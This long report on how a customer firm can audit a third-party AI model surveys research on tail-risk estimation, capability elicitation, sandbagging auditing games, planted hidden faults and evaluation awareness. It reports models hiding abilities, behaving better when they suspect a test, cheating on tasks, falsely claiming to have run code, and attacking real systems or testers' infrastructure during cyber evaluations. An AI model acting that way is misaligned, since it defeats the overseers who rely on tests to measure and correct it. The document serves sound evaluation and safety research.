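Jones and colleagues try to overcome the sample-size problem by using more information from each question than whether it passed. They estimate each question's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

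They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A tenfold error is large, but a clean run of 900 tests would have given no estimate of the worst case.

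The laboratory firm would have trouble using the method. Jones and colleagues mostly computed elicitation probabilities from the model's word probabilities, which customers often can't see. In a smaller experiment they instead sampled at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 questions, or at least a million answers in total. A forecast from 1,000 questions would still take 100,000 answers. The method also needs some failures, because a question that never produces a harmful answer has no usable score. Where fewer than ten questions had produced a harmful answer, Jones and colleagues took 500 samples per question. They also assume that the test questions resemble those in real use, so the firm would still have the problem of the missing printouts.

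Newer methods need fewer samples, but most need more access to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can use just 500 samples to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 that a given question produces a harmful answer. It takes answers from an unsafe model and weights them to match the model under test, which normally requires the tested model's word probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity to find half-written answers that seem likely to go wrong, and concentrates sampling on those.

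One recent method needs only prompts and answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, with as few as 200 evaluations. They keep the prompts that produced the worst answers, generate variations on them, raise the threshold for how bad an answer must be, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts meet the threshold each time, four rounds reach answers bad enough to have a probability of one in 10,000.

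The method works because Eshra and colleagues measured overlong and repetitive answers, which come in degrees. An invented control experiment is harder to grade from slightly bad to very bad. Their prompts are also artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The firm could use the method to compare how much two models tend to run up its bill, but not to find out how often customers will get false results.

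### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 3/n rule, for example, assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the right population. Casper and colleagues add that testers bias the results by their choice of inputs, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

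Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adjust its answers to please a user's politics. To rule this out, a tester who sees only outputs can only collect answers that weren't adjusted. A tester with white-box access could train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, and the failure is stronger evidence than any number of good answers. The researchers accept that such techniques are still imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones.

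Cen and Alur argue that the same training data, training procedure or model architecture can produce models that behave very differently. Only the trained model gives an auditor evidence about the system that people will use, so they consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. Such access also lets an auditor run the same test on different models, which would be useful to a firm that might change providers.

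Cen and Alur go too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. The provider might serve customers a different version from the one tested, or the model might behave differently when tested. They acknowledge that making sure audit evidence reflects deployed behaviour is still an unsolved problem. They also say that black-box access isn't always sufficient, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. Cen and Alur have the better case when the aim is to estimate how often an assistant makes a visible mistake, but Casper and colleagues do when somebody wants to show that a dangerous capability is absent.

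Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and deciding in advance what to presume. If a firm presumes that the assistant it deploys is safe, a clean run of tests fails to refute that presumption but can't confirm it. If the firm instead presumes that the assistant fails in at least 1 in 1,000 conversations, about 3,000 clean, independent tests on real traffic would let it reject that presumption at the usual 5% level. No number of clean tests would let it reject the presumption that the assistant fails on some input.

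The firm therefore has to decide before testing what failure rate it can accept. For invented control experiments, it might accept one in 1,000, or decide that 200 misled customers a month is too many and pay for a larger sample. For help with a biological weapon, even the lowest failure rate it could afford to test for would be far too high.

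## Testing for dangerous capabilities through a public interface

The laboratory firm also needs to know whether the new model can help with a biological weapon at all. Evaluators test for a dangerous capability in roughly five steps. They describe the threat, choose a task to stand in for it, get the best performance they can out of the model, score the results, and judge the threat from the scores. A customer can attempt every step through a public interface, but it will have trouble getting the model's best performance and even more trouble interpreting the result when the model fails.

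### A test from threat to conclusion

Suppose the firm worries that someone with a login and little training will use the assistant to grow a dangerous organism. A useful threat model has to state who this person is, what they already have, and where they would fail without help. The firm's biologists might decide that the main obstacle is troubleshooting, because a novice can easily find written protocols but doesn't know what to do when a culture keeps dying. A quiz about pathogens then wouldn't measure whether the assistant can help a novice past that obstacle.

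The firm shouldn't test this with a real pathogen, so it needs a proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skill. Its biologists could collect 50 problems from their past work with harmless organisms, all of them problems whose causes are now known. The model would read each record up to the point where the scientist got stuck, then explain what went wrong. Open questions like these suit the threat better than multiple-choice ones. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models on chemical, biological and cyber dangers, multiple-choice results overstate what a model would reveal from memory, because it only has to recognise the right answer.

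The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance. The firm could start with brief instructions, then add detailed ones, worked examples, equipment manuals and a search tool, and let the model try each problem several times. A person can also help when the model gets stuck on something unrelated to the skill being tested. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent forgot where it had stored some credentials, but finished the job after a person stepped in. If the test had allowed no help, the result might have been recorded as a failure. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need large samples to measure average performance, but that a few well-supported attempts can reveal more about the best a model can do.

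Two of the firm's biologists could then score the answers without knowing which model or set-up produced them. An automated grader would be cheaper but might be biased towards some models. In *FUSE*, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge shifted the harm scores of models in the GPT family by 7.9 points. A few novices should also attempt the problems with and without the assistant, because the threat depends on how much the assistant helps a novice.

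Finally, the firm has to interpret the score. If the model solves 40 of the 50 problems, it can troubleshoot harmless cultures at least that well. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. They add that testers still have to assume the test task is a good proxy for the real one, so the biologists must argue that skill with harmless cultures would also help with a pathogen.

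If the model solves only five problems, the firm has shown only that one combination of instructions, tools and budget did not get it to solve more. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, likewise argues that a published capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Why a model might fail

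A low score has at least eight possible explanations, and only one of them is that the model lacks the ability.

| Possible explanation | What would settle it | Can a customer rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Asking a version without refusal training | Only open refusals are visible; a vague answer can look like ignorance |
| A filter blocked the request or answer | Turning the filter off, or reading the provider's logs | Only if the interface reports every block |
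| The prompt was weak | Trying better instructions and worked examples | Partly, since there is always another prompt to try |
| The tools were poor | Building better software around the model | Partly, given enough programming time |
| The model had too little computation | Raising the budget until the score levels off | Often, if the customer can pay and rate limits allow it |
| The model underperformed deliberately | Training it on correct examples of the same task | No, unless the provider sells fine-tuning and accepts the examples |
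| The test was faulty | Having an expert check the questions and read the answers | Usually |
| The model lacks the ability | Ruling out everything above | Yes, with one genuine success |

Filtering is a particular problem because a provider can do it silently. *FUSE* covers twelve models, and its measure of silent filtering ranged from 0 to 78.6%. With that much filtering, the results could not cleanly separate what a model would do from what the provider's service let through.

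Suppose one service has no safeguards and a model that can usefully answer only 1% of dangerous requests. Another has a model that can answer 80%, with safeguards that stop 98.75% of those answers. Both would give useful answers to 1% of requests, so a customer couldn't tell them apart. But if the second provider loosened its safeguards until they stopped only 90%, its service would give useful answers to 8%.

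The firm can partly distinguish refusal from inability, without trying to bypass the safeguards, by asking questions in pairs. If the model declines a question about a dangerous organism but solves a harmless problem that requires the same skill, it probably has the skill. If it also fails on the harmless problem, refusal is a less likely explanation, though a strict biology filter may block harmless questions too.

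### How much elicitation changes the result

A model's test score can change a lot without any change to the model. Barnett and Thiergart describe an older test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another group then gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

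Much of the recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The expense comes from repeating such runs across many tasks.

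McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked beyond cybersecurity. They gave the model a bigger token budget, summaries of earlier work so that it could keep going, and permission to submit more than one answer, all simple measures that any tester could copy. On one exam of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens where published tests typically allow 64,000. They ran the tasks twice, once telling the model whether each answer was correct and once only confirming receipt. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark.

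AISI's later summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. It also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models on cyber tasks, that length rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, so a tester using the smaller budget would have greatly underestimated what the models could do.

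Running more attempts does not make up for giving the model too few tokens in each one. AISI has a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, 3,000 attempts would presumably all have failed, and the 3/n rule would have given an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate. That limit would apply only to attempts with the same budget.

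Even very large token budgets may be too small to show a model's full capability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and finds no budget at which performance levelled off. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

Extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The firm's troubleshooting problems are probably more like HealthBench as long as the assistant only answers questions, because the model can't try its suggestions in the lab. The firm might therefore learn more from several separate answers than from one very long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found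 that spreading the budget over several attempts worked best on HealthBench and the expert exam, where the model had no tools. If the firm later lets the assistant analyse data or plan experiments with software, it should test larger budgets again.

A test with a small computing budget can also mislead a firm comparing its current model with the new one. AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra computation, so such a test misses more of the new model's ability than of the old one's. The two models could get similar scores and still differ greatly in ability. To check, the firm could run both models at three or four budgets and see whether their scores are still rising at the highest.

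### Models that underperform deliberately

A bigger testing budget doesn't help if the model is hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging could result from the model's concealed aims, but a developer could also cause it accidentally by trying to remove a dangerous ability and only teaching the model to hide it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting behaviors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

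In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train them. The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model anyone should deploy.

Most of the misleading evidence came from the black-box methods. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Changing the prompts misled the blue team because some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task. One honest model was a copy, padded to look larger, of the weak model that the blue team used as a trusted reference. The blue team put the probability that this model was sandbagging at 95%, though the game's rules rewarded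 high confidence.

Looking inside the models worked somewhat better. The blue team trained probes to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, and these gave Cedar consistently high deception scores across many tests. But double negatives also raised the scores, which made an honest model look suspicious. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to base its decisions on them.

In the second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained Cedar repeatedly on a stronger model's correct solution to one test question. Cedar's performance recovered fully, and the blue team identified it as a sandbagger. By the end, the team had classified two of the five models correctly.

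It ran out of time to try the same training on the other sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking tasks. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised the score by only 13 points, so most of the gain was not evidence of sandbagging. One of the honest models also gained 10 points on a science test after training, which kept it under suspicion.

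Training was therefore much better at bringing out an ability than at showing whether the model had been hiding it. For a company deciding whether a model is dangerous, the ability matters more than the reason for the earlier low score. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes training on a few correct demonstrations as a strong method. The method it proposes instead intervenes on the model's internals, which customers can't access.

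Detection was probably harder in the game than it would usually be today, because the red team trained its models specifically to fool the testers. In an easier practice game, the blue team identified one of two sandbaggers from transcripts and accused no honest models. Training may also have looked more effective than it would be against a real sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own. One blue team and ten models across both games are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

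The laboratory firm can read transcripts and vary its prompts, the two methods that misled the blue team most, but it can't use probes. If its provider sells fine-tuning for the new model, the firm could train it on a correct solution to one of the harmless troubleshooting problems. That might bring out a general troubleshooting skill the model had been hiding. But it probably wouldn't reveal a model that held back only on pathogens, because in the game, training on one kind of task didn't reliably expose sandbagging confined to another. To look for sandbagging on pathogens, the firm would need to train the model on dangerous examples, which no provider should accept.

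### The same model with its safeguards off

AISI tests models under conditions that a customer can't reproduce. It tests them with the developers' cyber filters switched off and may give them internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. In December 2026 it published the results of its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier simulations, but not in this one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that each model started on a separate machine connected to the network, but had no login for the network. The model had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering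 the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

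AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. A customer who ran the same test through OpenAI's ordinary interface might get very different results. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Astra is the model that can break into the network, but because it refuses more often, a customer could easily conclude that it was the less capable of the two.

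The laboratory firm could pay for the computation, since twelve runs at $168 come to about $2,000, a fifth of its budget. But it lacks the simulated network, the specialists to build one, and a version of the model with its safeguards off.

Three conditions made AISI's test easier for the models. A mistake in the network's router let them reach protected services more directly than AISI had intended, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models could break into a well-defended company. But according to Zorz, AISI expects that better software, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results.

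Failures by expert testers need the same careful reading. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, concludes that the capabilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI used different targets and conditions, so its result doesn't contradict Irregular's. But less than three months later, Zero Energy would have surprised anyone who had read Irregular's sentence as a limit on what the model could do.

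### What providers let customers test

A customer may also need the provider's permission to run these tests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even necessary safety testing can violate a provider's standard terms of service. They want providers to offer outside evaluators a legal safe harbour, which would protect testing that the terms otherwise forbid. Without this protection, a customer that tests in good faith risks losing its account.

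This risk is serious for the laboratory firm because its assistant depends on the same provider, and a ban on the whole organisation would cut off every customer. Before sending requests it expects the model to refuse, the firm should ask the provider in writing whether it may send them, how many it may send, and whom to contact if an automatic check blocks it. It could also ask for a separate test account so that a block would not interrupt the product.

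A separate account creates another problem, because the model may not treat all accounts alike. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse more dual-use cybersecurity requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The firm's first hundred test questions could therefore get its account flagged and change how the model answers the next hundred. If the success rate then fell, the firm might mistake the change in its account's status for a limit on the model's ability.

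The firm can watch for this by asking the same few harmless questions at the beginning, middle and end of the test. If the model starts refusing questions it answered before, the provider has probably changed how it treats the account. The firm should then stop and contact the provider, since any further results would come from a different service from the one its customers use.

Vetted-access programmes offer a legitimate way to test with fewer blocks. If Anthropic gave the firm access to Mythos for testing, the firm could try its harmless troubleshooting problems on both Mythos and Fable. The two have the same weights, so if Mythos solved a problem that Fable repeatedly blocked, the difference would show the effect of Fable's extra safeguards. The firm would still have less access than AISI or Anthropic's own testers, because Mythos keeps any refusals it learned in training and vetted access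 doesn't include the helpful-only version. A firm that sells a product built on Fable would also have to keep the two sets of results separate, because its users won't have Mythos.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing to find dangerous abilities can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than potential attackers at finding them. A customer that keeps to the rules can't count on that, because an attacker can ignore the terms of use, may have far more money, and can retrain the model if its weights are public or stolen. A low score on the firm's 50 harmless problems therefore wouldn't justify looser checks on who may use the assistant, but the problems are still worth running because a high score would justify tighter ones.

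## Hidden behaviour and models that recognise tests

The laboratory firm's assistant could pass every test and still invent control experiments for customers. It might invent them only in narrow circumstances that no test reproduced, which is the situation Srivastava's theorems describe. Or it might behave better whenever a conversation looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of a likely test "evaluation awareness". More varied tests are more likely to reproduce the narrow circumstances, and more realistic tests are harder for the model to recognise. The two problems can also occur together, because a model may misbehave only when it detects signs that nobody is checking.

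### Planting a fault and looking for it

Nobody knows how many hidden behaviours an ordinary model has, so nobody can say what share of them an audit finds. Blind auditing experiments avoid this problem by having one team train a behaviour into a model and a second team search for it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the behaviour, so they can count how often auditors miss it. They can also give some auditors more access than others and measure how much the extra access helps. The sandbagging game described earlier was an experiment of this kind, limited to deliberate underperformance.

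Marks and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, according to Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Auditors could recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret, but asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions. In Lamerton and Roger's own study, five prompting methods never detected a planted loyalty to a politician unless the auditors knew which politician it was. Even then, the methods succeeded in at most 17% of attempts if the auditors didn't know what triggered the behaviour. Without the politician's name, an automated auditing tool called Petri couldn't reliably tell altered models from unaltered ones.

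Prompting did no better in a November 2026 experiment. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One model in each pair had a fault, such as flattering the user, leaving out clear risks or recommending quick fixes that do harm later. That model showed the fault only when its instructions indicated that answers went to users without review. The researchers trained the other model to behave well whatever its instructions.

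They then attacked all ten models in ten ways without looking inside them. In five of the attacks, they wrote the opening words of the model's answer themselves, hoping it would continue in the same way. In the other five, they asked the model to play a character other than an AI assistant, so that its safety training might not apply. They collected 1,000 answers from each model, 100 per attack, and another language model judged whether the answers showed the fault. The rates for the faulty and sound models were indistinguishable.

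The trigger was an ordinary English phrase. The laboratory firm could easily put a similar phrase in its own instructions, since nobody reviews the assistant's answers before customers read them. If it tested the model without those instructions, it would miss a fault of this kind.

### What limited retraining adds

Kane and colleagues next retrained the models on 450 open examples of each fault, with no mention of review. Almost any model would learn the fault if training could change all its parameters, so they made learning harder by letting training change only a small, randomly chosen share. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should then learn it more fully than one that starts from nothing. When training could change 5% of the parameters, the model that already had the behaviour did learn it more fully in all five pairs.

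An auditor of a commercial model has no fault-free version to compare it with, so the researchers also tried comparing different behaviours within one model. Let e(p) be the model's score for showing a behaviour after a share p of its parameters is trained on that behaviour, and let R = e(p)/e(1). If R is close to 1 when p is small, the model probably had the behaviour already. With small p, four of the five faulty models had R close to 1 for their own fault and not for the others. The exception was the lazy model, which processed only some items in a list. All five models, including that one, struggled to learn this behaviour.

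The auditor doesn't need to guess the behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues took seven altered models built by other researchers and retrained them on examples merely related to their faults. To expose a model's scepticism about particular AI laws, for instance, they used examples of dismissing safety checks and urging quick releases. The method distinguished all seven from the unaltered original. But they had picked these seven partly because the faults already showed clearly, so subtler faults may be harder to expose.

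The most useful result for a deployer concerns a fault that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this with their own test prompts, but Chowdhury and colleagues had found it earlier in 2026 with a large automated search for prompts that make models behave unexpectedly. After limited retraining on 5% of the trainable parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

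An assistant that claims to have run code it never ran is behaving much like one that invents a control experiment. The laboratory firm could safely write 450 examples of invented results, and its provider might agree to train on them. But the firm would also need a fine-tuning service that restricts training to a random subset of the parameters. Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could modify their existing services to allow this. They haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and the method requires auditors to think of a behaviour before they can write examples of it.

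### How often models suspect a test

O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which models told tests from real use very reliably. Models didn't always say when they recognised a test. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls first seeing a model say so spontaneously with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases.

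A far higher figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs in one test the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In some of those runs, the model may have dismissed the idea or behaved as it would have anyway. Because the figure comes from a test, it also doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 would suspect a test while helping a customer with a dying cell culture.

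Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which requires access to the model's internals. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews transcripts of Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The difference between 43% and 96% isn't surprising, since a model can often suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, and the tests were different.

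Neither figure shows whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect, which readers need to adjust the card's other results.

### When suspicion changes behaviour

Anyone who can write a prompt can look for such an effect by telling the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Even so, a firm that took 7% as Fable 5.2's normal rate would badly underestimate how often the model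 cheats.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests with similar decisions the agents made in real use. All six models did worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. One plausible explanation is that a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence ignores a warning it would heed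 in real use.

It would be risky for a deployer to dismiss bad test results on the grounds that the model thought the situation was simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other providers' models. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

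A model can therefore mistake real use for a test, or the reverse. If the laboratory firm's assistant thought a customer's order was a practice exercise, it might be careless with real reagents and money.

A model's good behaviour is harder to explain than its bad behaviour. The technology news site XenoSpectrum, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The reason could be better training or more awareness of tests. If the developer and a government institute can't agree, a customer with an ordinary account has little chance of finding the reason.

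### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need to see and change what happens inside a model. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published with AVERI in May 2026, starts from an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Researchers edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often the model took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Customers who can't read or edit a model's reasoning can't run this experiment.

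Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found written signs of awareness in 0.8% of cases and unwritten signs in 6.5%. With a newer technique for translating internal activity into words, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misconduct increased.

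Apollo Research therefore asks for access to the model's full written reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. If a provider can reduce its model's awareness of tests, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do so too. They should also get whatever access the provider's own testers relied on, unless the provider can show that outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo suggests using secure, isolated testing environments to protect the provider's secrets.

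The experiments support most of Apollo's argument. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because its work depends on access to models, but the o3 result is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can hide misconduct. Apollo goes further than the evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that this awareness materially affects every black-box result, because the effect depends on the model and the task. Fable 5.1 cheated about as often whether or not the prompt mentioned a benchmark, and OpenAI's agents didn't behave significantly differently when researchers told them about the evaluation.

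Customers can give a model a reason to suspect a test, as peralice did with the added line, but they can't remove a suspicion it already has. If the assistant behaves well both with and without the line, its behaviour may not depend on whether it suspects a test, or it may have recognised the test both times. Someone who could suppress the suspicion could tell which.

### What auditors can find by prompting alone

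An automated auditing agent is a language model that tests another one. Petri, for example, takes short written instructions on what to look for, holds a conversation with the model under test, and passes the transcript to judge models, which score it for concerning behaviours. The laboratory firm could tell such an agent to play a hurried scientist who keeps asking for a missing control result. Unlike a fixed list of questions, the agent can change its approach during the conversation, which matters for faults that take time to appear. Kane and colleagues give the example of Gemma3-27b-it, an open-weight Google model that expresses apparent distress only after several exchanges.

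Some weaknesses of agents like this come from whoever sets them up. The agents search where they are instructed to, and the judges can be wrong. The conversations may also read like a language model's idea of a scientist, which could suggest to the model being tested that it is in a test.

Searching by prompt does work on some natural faults. Chowdhury and colleagues used it to find Qwen's false claims about running code, without first training the model or knowing which fault to look for. A small firm would struggle to match the scale of that search, but it could use the finding to check its own assistant for the same fault.

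Models don't always behave well in tests, so testers can also find misbehaviour by reading what the models do. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its test transcripts, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a cyber test impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's testing infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. In September 2026, AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

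The planted faults in blind experiments may make prompting look weaker than it is, because Kane and colleagues tied each fault to one condition, while natural faults may appear in more situations. But planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher giving a personal view in May 2026, wrote that auditors who have internal access or can write the start of a model's answers can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it. Taylor added that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what more capable models will require. Taylor's view is more optimistic than Kane and colleagues' results with the same kind of attack, perhaps because a model that has only learned to leave out risks under one condition has no goal to reveal. Since the evidence points both ways, detection rates from these experiments are not a reliable guide to detection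 rates for commercial models.

More realistic tests should also be harder to recognise. If the firm replays a customer's conversation, including the spelling mistakes and half-finished thoughts, nobody wrote those messages as a test. peralice's results support this a little. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the tasks designed to tempt it, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. That is only one task, and a model can still recognise a replay, for instance when a tool returns an implausible result.

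### What a deployer may conclude from a clean audit

A clean audit should be more reassuring the more likely the audit was to find the fault. Let h be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden fault, and d the probability that the audit finds the fault if it is there. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability of a fault after a clean result is h(1 − d)/(1 − hd). Suppose the laboratory firm starts at 10%. A clean result lowers the probability to about 1% if the audit finds 90% of such faults, and to about 5% if it finds half of them. If the audit can't tell faulty models from sound ones, as with Kane and colleagues' ten attacks, the probability stays at 10% however many answers the firm collects.

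The firm can roughly estimate d with a small blind experiment. One employee could secretly add an instruction to a test copy of the assistant, such as to invent a reading whenever a user uploads a scanned printout. A colleague who doesn't know about the instruction would then audit that copy and a normal one. After doing this with ten different faults, the firm would know roughly what share its audit catches. The estimate would probably be too high, because a model may reveal a written instruction when an auditor asks about it but be unable to describe behaviour it learned in training.

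Evaluation awareness also weakens the 3/n rule. In the worst case, the assistant hides its fault every time it suspects a test, and only the remaining tests count. If it suspected a test in 43% of 3,000 clean conversations, 1,710 would count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 570. If it suspected a test in 96%, only 120 would count, and the limit would be one in 40, or 5,000 failures a month for the firm. The real limit is probably much lower, since a model often considers whether it is being tested without changing what it does. But a customer who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning can't reliably tell which tests to discard.

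The way a test begins can matter as much as the number of tests. In one round of evaluations, AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in any model it tested. But when it gave the models sabotage attempts to continue, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued them 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Reporting only the first result would have been accurate but would have hidden this difference between the models.

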